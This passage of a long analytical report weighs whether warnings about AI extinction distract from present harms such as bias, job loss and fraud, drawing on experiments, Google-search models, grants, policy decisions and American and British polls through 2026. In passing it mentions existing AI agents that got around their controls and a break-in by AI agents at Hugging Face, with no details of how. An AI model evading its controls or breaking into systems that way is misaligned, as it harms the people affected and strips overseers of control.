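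The experiment's biggest limitation is that it tested readers rather than institutions. Nobody in it had to drop a story about wrongful arrests to make room for one about extinction. An editor may have to, and readers can't worry about arrests they never hear about. A legislator with time for one bill, or a foundation with money for one grant, faces the same kind of choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, concludes that they are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open how talk of catastrophe affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

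Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who co-wrote "AI as normal technology", has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He changed his mind before the experiments appeared, partly because the ethics and safety communities seemed to benefit from each other's influence on policy even though they were reluctant to work together.

### What happened to searches, grants and policy

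Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that institutions were not distracted either. Much of their evidence comes from an analysis of December 2023 that looked at what happened to present harms after extinction became news that spring. It covered five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At the British summit in November, however, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.
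- **Google searches.** Searches for 11 of 14 topics, which included algorithmic bias and leading AI ethics researchers and organisations, were higher after the wave of extinction coverage than in the months before it.
- **Followers on Twitter.** Well-known critics of present harms kept gaining followers, some of them faster than before.
- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five.
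- **Environmental politics.** Concern about climate change doesn't seem to have made rich countries neglect air pollution, which they had mostly begun to control before they took up the climate.

Interest in every aspect of AI was rising after the release of ChatGPT, so higher numbers after the scare don't rule out a distraction. Interest in bias might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The analysis included a statistical model of Google searches meant to correct for this, in which interest in AI as a whole could affect interest in existential risk and in each of the other topics.

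The model's results are roughly balanced. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. For the other ten topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

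These numbers depend on the almost certainly false assumption that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. One magazine article about a quarrel between Bender and people who fear extinction would lead readers to look up both. There were probably other causes of this sort, according to the analysis itself. A search for Bender also isn't the same as attention to wrongful arrests, since many people in 2023 would have come across her as a critic of extinction talk.

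The evidence from grants has a different weakness. Foundations take months to make decisions, so awards in August 2023 may be poor evidence of the effects of a statement published in May. All five strands also stop after about eight months, so they are good evidence against a collapse in support for work on present harms in 2023 but can't rule out a slower decline. The analysis came from someone working in AI governance and closer to the safety camp, and Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the later article, works at the Future of Life Institute.

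Swoboda and colleagues argue more systematically, dividing the complaint into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it brings AI companies investment, lets their executives dominate policy debates, shifts public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would harm work on present problems. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. On legislation, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

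This is persuasive against the idea that talk of extinction had taken over politics, but less so against the modest complaint that some officials spent time on the wrong things, since a critic needs only one of the four effects to be real. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction and some real conflicts over technical priorities. For example, if a developer mainly fears biased output, cleaning the training data may be the best use of its engineers, but it might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

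### Whether the shift changes what governments do

More talk of extinction among officials hurts the victims of present harms only if it changes decisions. Richards and colleagues suggest that a government might run out of time for other laws, or might pass a law against a future danger that makes a present one worse. For instance, limits on releasing AI models openly might help keep dangerous systems under control, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and easier for a few companies to dominate the market.

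This second problem is a conflict between remedies, which is more specific than a shortage of attention and wouldn't be solved by extra time and money. A parliament with unlimited time would still have to decide whether to restrict open models. But people who fear only present harms disagree about open models too.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos by people who fear extinction, people who want AI to advance faster, and critics of present harms. It concludes that each group's story could narrow the range of policies that governments consider. If officials see AI mainly as a machine that could escape human control, they may ask how to test it before release and forget to ask whether a welfare office should use it at all. This is plausible, but manifestos are only evidence of what their writers want governments to do. Showing that a story narrowed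 policy would require finding options that officials dropped because of it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues more bluntly that policy attention and funding are going to safeguards nobody can design until the feared system exists. This was easier to believe when the feared systems were all hypothetical. By 2026, developers could study how existing agents had got around their controls, and the findings might be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

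The British summit is the clearest case of catastrophe taking up most of an agenda. Its organisers argued in advance that catastrophic misuse and loss of control cross borders, while existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. The defence works only if somebody else does deal with the problems the summit leaves out, so the agenda alone can't show whether the summit was part of a division of labour or a distraction.

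### Which risks deserve the attention

If work on extinction risk does take time and money from work on present harms, whether that is a loss depends on how serious and how likely each danger is. The critics often make assumptions about this that their opponents reject.

Price argues for paying attention to unlikely catastrophes with the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them, and seven people died when the shuttle exploded in January 1986. NASA's management had said it was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers at the agency thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100.

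Price proposes commercial aviation as a very crude safety standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. If people insist on that level of safety for a few hundred passengers, they should hardly accept less for everyone on Earth. On this view, the editors of *Nature* put the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who want to set the risk aside need to be extremely confident that it is negligible, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that confident.

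Richards and colleagues reply that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is bad enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. They point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could end civilisation, because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. They also suspect that most AI researchers don't believe in the danger, because researchers who did would want to stop all AI research.

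Price answers that the wager is a problem only for tiny probabilities, and that experts give much higher ones for AI. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that an estimate above 10 per cent for the next decade was "not unreasonable", a remark Ball reports with some exasperation. Nobody puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid nearly that high. The point about researchers is also less convincing now that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have asked for help preparing to slow down.

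Ball objects that arguing about numbers concedes too much. He thinks the AI industry set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on the end of civilisation. But the numbers still matter, because someone who thinks the risk is one in ten should want far more attention paid to it than someone who thinks it is one in a billion.

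Price's principle is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't settle how much of the available effort should go to preventing it. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors and 95 already work on catastrophic risk. The next inspector might do more good investigating biased hiring tools, even if extinction is by far the worse outcome, because the first 95 are already doing the most useful work on catastrophic risk. The reverse would hold if 95 were working on bias. The fourth premise is therefore about how to use the next hour or pound, and people can disagree about it while agreeing about the size of both risks.

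Several critics accept that catastrophic risks are worth some effort. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable for the systems people build and use. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, would shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how AI is embedded in society, since any future AI would have to grow out of those conditions. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends institutions that reduce existing risks and can respond to new ones.

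From the other side, Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Where that is true, the second premise fails, because the same work addresses both dangers. Richards and colleagues think the benefit runs mostly in one direction, and that putting existential risk first can damage work on known harms, whereas putting known harms first does not damage work on existential risk. But they concede that research on detecting manipulative AI, which some people do because they fear extinction, would be useful straight away.

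### Whether companies promote the fear to avoid regulation

Critics often add that the distraction is deliberate, and that AI companies talk about extinction so that governments will leave their current products alone. This claim about motive is separate from the claim about distraction, because a warning could crowd out other problems, or fail to, whether or not it is sincere.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in most detail in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco companies stalled by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies stall more effectively by flooding the debate with future dangers. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes when executives began to warn about the end of civilisation. None of these executives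 paused, including those who signed the letter asking for a pause.

Kayser-Bril also traces how the idea entered official language. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

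The sequence of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits others. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and seeing it might have made officials more worried about advanced AI. Many of the people who signed the warnings were academics with nothing to sell. The pause letter's signatories also called for a government moratorium if labs did not pause voluntarily, which would be an odd request from someone trying to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril has no document in which an executive describes the plan. He thinks it more likely that companies noticed the story was working and kept telling it than that they agreed on it in secret.

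One reason for doubt is that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues observe. Kayser-Bril agrees that even the nuclear industry never tried to frighten people with its own reactors, but takes this as a sign of how new the strategy is. It could equally be a sign that frightening people is a bad way to avoid regulation.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Kayser-Bril's. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of regulation in American states (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies get the rules that suit them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack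 "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

One critic thinks companies spread fear to escape regulation, and another thinks Anthropic spreads it to bring regulation about. Both could be right if they have different rules in mind. A large company might welcome a safety test that its smaller rivals can't afford and still oppose having to compensate people its chatbot has harmed. But a theory is very hard to test if both support for regulation and opposition to it count as proof of the same cynical motive. How companies respond to particular bills is much better evidence of their motives than their speeches are.

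Some people have made the distraction claim while working for AI companies. If working for an AI company discredits a warning about extinction, it should also discredit an argument against worrying about it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Swoboda and colleagues note that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risks at the British summit and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article with Richards, is a vice president at Google.

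Large companies in general rarely talk about catastrophe either. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks at all, and estimates the figure at 62 per cent for the largest 1,000. Those that do acknowledge risks mostly name operational ones such as discrimination. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the finding is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. But it suggests that firms without a frontier model to sell see no advantage in frightening people about AI.

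The most defensible version of the claim is that executives can benefit from warning about catastrophe even if they are sincere. A warning that a product could end the world also makes the product sound powerful, which may attract investors and lead politicians to turn to its makers for advice. That is a good reason to get advice from people outside the companies, about the companies' reassurances as much as their warnings.

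### The claim in reverse

Some people who fear extinction think that attention is instead being drawn away from existential risk. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said during the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul that large technology companies were doing this to delay regulation. The institute's newsletter reports that he, too, compared the companies to the tobacco industry, and that he wanted policymakers to deal with both ongoing harms and growing risks. Others in the safety camp complain that quarrels about offensive chatbots have used up the time and goodwill they need to prevent disaster.

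Clegg's remarks are the sort of thing Tegmark had in mind, but they are no better evidence of a strategy than von der Leyen's speech. A company may talk about present harms because its customers and regulators are complaining about them. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, as one would expect of any firm with a reputation to protect.

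The research on COVID-19 and the climate fits the reverse claim, that present harms distract from catastrophe, better than the original. It found that an immediate threat took attention away from a slower and more uncertain one. If AI follows the same pattern, a wave of AI-enabled fraud would push extinction out of the news, while talk of extinction might have a weaker effect on coverage of fraud. Richards and colleagues say that putting present harms first does not impair work on existential risk, but they don't test this, and the pandemic suggests that it can at least reduce attention to that risk.

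*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up only a small part of the news about AI risks in the 27 countries it covered. This makes it hard to believe that coverage of existential risk had displaced coverage of present harms, but it doesn't show that the reverse had happened. Editors may have thought that existential risk deserved little space, so the amount of coverage each subject gets can't settle whether one distracts from the other.

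Hoes and Gilardi's data could help show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risk, since one group read only about immediate harms. Their article concentrates on whether existential headlines reduce concern about immediate harms, and a finding in one direction may not hold in the other. Learning that AI might kill everyone could make people more suspicious of all AI, while a story about a faulty hiring tool could make AI look too incompetent to threaten anybody.

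Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gives researchers a way to test whether the original claim holds for institutions, because extinction suddenly filled the news for reasons that had little to do with any change in discrimination or fraud. They could count news stories, parliamentary hearings and new grants concerned with present harms in the months before and after, and see which subjects lost attention. If reporting on wrongful arrests fell while coverage of sport and tax held steady, the distraction claim would have the direct evidence it lacks. To test the reverse, they would need to track hearings and grants on catastrophic risk in the months after a sudden scandal about a present harm.

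## Whether public concern about both has grown with capabilities

A better AI system can do more people's jobs and can also be harder to control. If the public notices both effects, each advance should make people more worried about both present harms and extinction, and one worry would not have to shrink for the other to grow.

Measuring whether public concern has grown requires poll questions repeated in the same words. Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI as rare, but several American pollsters have now repeated their questions often enough to show a trend.

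METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes a measure of AI capability called the time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 METR was reporting up to 27 hours. The later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the ratio between the two is rough, but the improvement was clearly very large.

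### Questions that pollsters have repeated

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2025) repeated the question and also tracked whether workers feared losing their own job or hours to AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether they think AI will reduce the number of jobs.

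The figures are percentages of Americans, except in the last row.

| Source | Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 (December) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | – |
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
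| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce the number of jobs | – | – | – | – | 56 (April) | 70 (March) |
| McClain and Park | AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | – | – | – | 64 | – | 71 |
| YouGov | Workers concerned about their own job or hours | – | – | 35 | 35 (March), 34 (August) | 35 (June) | 36 (April) |
| METR | Time horizon of the best models | – | – | – | – | About 1 hour (March) | Up to 27 hours (November) |

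From early 2025 onwards, most of these figures fit the prediction. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs rose by 14 points in a year in Quinnipiac's polls and by 6 points, to 79 per cent, in Gallup's, while the time horizon grew from an hour to more than a day. Worry about extinction rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025, but with about 1,100 people in each survey, that rise is only just larger than chance would often produce.

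The rise seems to have continued among some Americans. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Unless moderates have become much less worried, more Americans now worry about extinction than in 2023.

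In Pew's surveys, by contrast, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stayed level overall for three years. Between 2023 and 2026, however, that share rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. The 2021 figure is not strictly comparable because Pew worded the question differently that year (Pew Research Center, 2026).

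In YouGov's polling, workers' concern about losing their own jobs to AI has hardly changed since 2023. People worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In April 2026, 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41 per cent of workers expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36 per cent were concerned about their own jobs (YouGov 2026). Similarly, 61 per cent of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but 19 per cent thought it would affect their own lives a lot.

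### Where the prediction fails

Models improved a great deal between April 2023 and December 2024, yet worry about extinction fell. YouGov (2023) recorded 43 per cent in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 per cent a year later. Small differences between the surveys might explain a point or two, but the fall is too large to be chance.

Everyday worry seems to have fallen as well. In Gallup's polling, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good dropped from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. Both kinds of concern fell, though they would be expected to rise if growing capabilities drove them.

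The timing of changes in public concern fits the news better than it fits advances in capabilities. YouGov's April 2023 survey came less than two weeks after the pause letter, and its November survey less than three weeks after the British summit. Extinction was unusually prominent at both times, which makes 2023 a high starting point. The jump in concern that Pew recorded also coincided with the months when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and read the early warnings.

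Worries about job losses and extinction have moved in opposite directions. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025, while worry about extinction rose between December 2024 and June 2025.

One reason public concern is only loosely connected to capabilities may be that much of the public hasn't noticed how capable AI has become. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 34 per cent of people thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37 per cent thought it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26 and 28 per cent. People who expect almost no progress in ten years can't be responding directly to the progress METR measures, but capabilities could still affect them through layoffs, news of incidents or the products they use.

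### Concern in Britain

British polls also show a sudden rise in 2023 in concern that AI could cause human extinction. In 2016, 5 per cent of Britons included robots or AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of extinction (YouGov, 2023). The figure rose by ten points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and warnings from researchers.

During the week of the British summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when AI came up, 50 per cent of Britons thought first of its effects on things like jobs and society, while 18 per cent thought first of human survival. These figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked, despite months of apocalyptic headlines. But when YouGov asked 1,287 British adults directly whether they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 75 per cent said yes.

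Economic worry was also widespread by 2026. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five expected civil unrest. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked the public mood to warnings from the industry that week.

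Some of the worry about jobs may have little to do with AI. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* describes a 13-point rise in general worry about employment, to 54 per cent, in a year when the labour market was slowing and one in eight employers had made people redundant. Someone who has just watched colleagues lose their jobs is likely to give a gloomier answer about AI too, even if AI didn't cause the redundancies.

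### What else might have raised concern

Warnings from inside the industry may have contributed to public concern. In September 2026, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was drawing attention, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

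The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. About half thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

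The September warnings came too late to explain the increases that pollsters had recorded by the spring and summer. They may have raised the autumn figures for extinction, but measuring that would require asking the same question just before and just after the warnings. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about everyday harm: 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March, and 53 per cent did in September. Concern about everyday harm stayed almost unchanged amid heavy news coverage of extinction, much as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would suggest.

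News about deaths connected with chatbots probably contributed to public concern too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides among people who had confided in chatbots, including a boy named Adam Raine. This coverage might help explain why Gallup found more people worried about harm in 2026, but it can't explain the rise in extinction worry by June 2025. Searches are also an unreliable measure of opinion because a single dramatic story can raise them for a week.

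Party politics fits one change since 2023 better than capabilities do. Liberals and conservatives have seen the same models improve, but only liberals have become more worried about extinction. As recently as October 2025, an American study by Clearer Thinking of 16 concerns found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

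President Donald Trump has presented AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a reversal that fits this explanation. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while among Republicans it rose from 45 to 56 per cent. This reversal preceded the September warnings. Overall confidence hardly changed, and majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

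The effect of personal experience on concern is harder to judge. Weekly use of AI rose from 28 per cent of Americans in March 2025 to 37 per cent in April 2026, according to YouGov, so use and concern grew together. But in June 2025, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI's effect on society to be positive, compared with 26 per cent of all Americans. Yet in a YouGov survey on possible ways for humanity to end, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned about AI, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it.

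Using a chatbot might convince people that the technology is both useful and powerful, or people already fascinated by AI might use it more and read more about its dangers. Comparing users with non-users at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Quinnipiac's figures give some reason to doubt that direct experience is the main cause. The share of Americans who said AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21 per cent in both April 2025 and March 2026, while expectations of harm rose by 11 points.

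Capabilities could still play a part in each of these explanations. If models had stopped improving in 2024, insiders might not have issued their warnings, and journalists would have had no break-in by AI agents to report. Improvements in AI may affect public opinion mainly when they cause an event or lead someone prominent to speak out, which would explain why concern rises in jumps and can fall between them.

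### What people told pollsters in autumn 2026

By the end of September, several polls had found majorities worried about some form of danger from advanced AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls are easy to mix up because their questions covered different things.

| Poll | Date in September 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
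|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who called it "almost certain" |
| CBS News | Published on 18 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| YouGov | 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
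| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published on 30 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 38% of them very concerned when counted among all adults |

The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and the 43 per cent that YouGov found in June 2025 does not show that concern rose by that much, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could reasonably be concerned that AI might threaten survival without being very worried that it will end the human race. The British figure of 75 per cent came from a similarly broad question.

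The party gap also depends on the wording. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. They differed more on pausing development, which 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported.

Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Both dangers are potentially catastrophic, so the result doesn't show greater concern about present harms. It does suggest that most Americans are not chiefly worried about the best-known extinction story, in which a machine turns against its makers.

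### Whether the same people hold both worries

Pollsters seldom publish how the answers to two questions overlap, but the totals set limits on it. In March 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 Americans about extinction and about 15 other possible effects of AI. It found that 37 per cent were concerned about extinction and 85 per cent about misleading deepfakes. That leaves only 15 per cent who didn't say they were concerned about deepfakes. Even if every one of them had feared extinction, another 22 per cent of the public must have had both worries:

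37 + 85 − 100 = 22

So about three in five of the people who feared extinction, at least, also worried about deepfakes. The replacement of human jobs concerned 77 per cent, and the same calculation shows that at least 14 per cent of the public, or nearly two in five of those who feared extinction, had both worries. The real overlaps are probably larger, since these are the smallest the percentages allow.

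Fewer than half as many people reported concern about extinction as worried about deepfakes, so more than half of those worried about deepfakes didn't report any concern about extinction. By September 2026, fear of extinction was more common, at least in Quinnipiac's broad wording. Of the people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a minimum of about half must also have been concerned about human survival.

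This is a serious problem for the two-camps claim if it is meant to describe the public. Some people worry about fraud and not extinction, but very few can be worried about extinction but relaxed about everything else AI does. The professional communities may still be divided, as their publications suggest, even if their audiences are not divided in the same way.

### Worry and salience

Salience is how highly people rank an issue among their concerns, and it can stay low even when they are very worried about the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll by the magazine *The Argument* of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

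A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two priorities, and only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did. Roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI that highly, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority, although rounding makes the exact ratio between the two groups uncertain.

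"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters. They had only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably name the cost of living even if extinction seems likely in fifty years. Many may also have been answering a question they had never thought about. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. The evidence given in the discussion is that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI was already most common.

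The 6 per cent may understate how much present harms matter to voters. A person who fears losing a job to AI can choose "jobs" or "the economy" as a top issue, and the poll would not count that as concern about AI. No other category covers extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2025, when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

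Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly that issue would damage Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. If AI follows this pattern, its low rank in the June 2026 poll is a poor guide to how voters would behave after a disaster or a wave of redundancies. The poll also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings.

### Which messages move people

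In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every danger as equally important.

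Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last among most groups, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among adults aged 18 to 24.

The ranking doesn't follow the division between mundane and apocalyptic risks. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, had modest appeal, but people more often picked inequality and mental health, both present harms, as least persuasive. The successful themes all involve victims people can easily picture, which also helps explain why jobs did so well even though most workers don't expect to lose their own.

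Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the article says early warnings of mortal danger moved its authors to act. They plan to campaign on jobs and children in the hope of winning rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. A finding that extinction messages fail supports this plan. But they had no obvious reason to want the danger they fear most to come last, and they admit that campaigns about everyday harms might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

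The method's limits matter more than the motive. A message that comes last in a forced choice may still persuade people who read it alone. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the average considerably. This happened with mental health, which would have scored about zero without a very unpopular line about an AI therapist. Participants also only said which messages were compelling, and nobody counted whether they signed anything afterwards.

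Events in autumn 2026 weaken part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. They saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but there is now such evidence for American liberals. They also thought people struggled to relate to a danger without precedent, but campaigners can now cite the July break-in as a partial precedent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

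But approving of a policy in a poll takes much less commitment than campaigning for it, and the autumn polls didn't ask people to choose between messages about jobs and extinction. Engagious's focus groups suggest that campaigners may not need to choose, since one message can cover both. A new study could test whether extinction still comes last by showing the same 18 messages to a new sample and counting how many people contact their representative after reading each one.

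## Who is heard in the press, in funding and by governments

Campaigners can test which warnings move the public, but the public doesn't decide whom journalists quote, donors fund or ministers meet. A person can also have one of these kinds of influence without the others. For example, a professor may appear in the newspapers every week and never meet a minister.

Some people think the AI safety community has too much influence, because a few rich donors and famous scientists have persuaded governments to plan for the risk of human extinction. Others think the AI ethics community does, because its concerns fill the news. Still others think companies have more influence than both communities.

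Counting who is heard can't settle whether existential risk gets too much attention, because that also depends on who ought to be heard. Existential risk gets more than its share of public debate when measured against the worries of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, but those worries aren't the only standard for dividing attention.

### How much of the news is about extinction

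*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* is the broadest measurement, covering English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI, 50.6 per cent described risks to society, such as lost jobs and manipulated elections, 32.9 per cent described legal problems and violations of rights, and 7.2 per cent described existential risks. An article could fall into several categories. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 per cent, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

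Catastrophic risk as a whole had more than 7 per cent of the coverage, because that figure leaves out stories about chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons, which were counted under "content safety". The figures are also rough, because a language model made mistakes in sorting the articles, and the researchers could open only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links. Subscription newspapers are therefore underrepresented. But the errors would have to be very large for catastrophic risk to have had most of the coverage.

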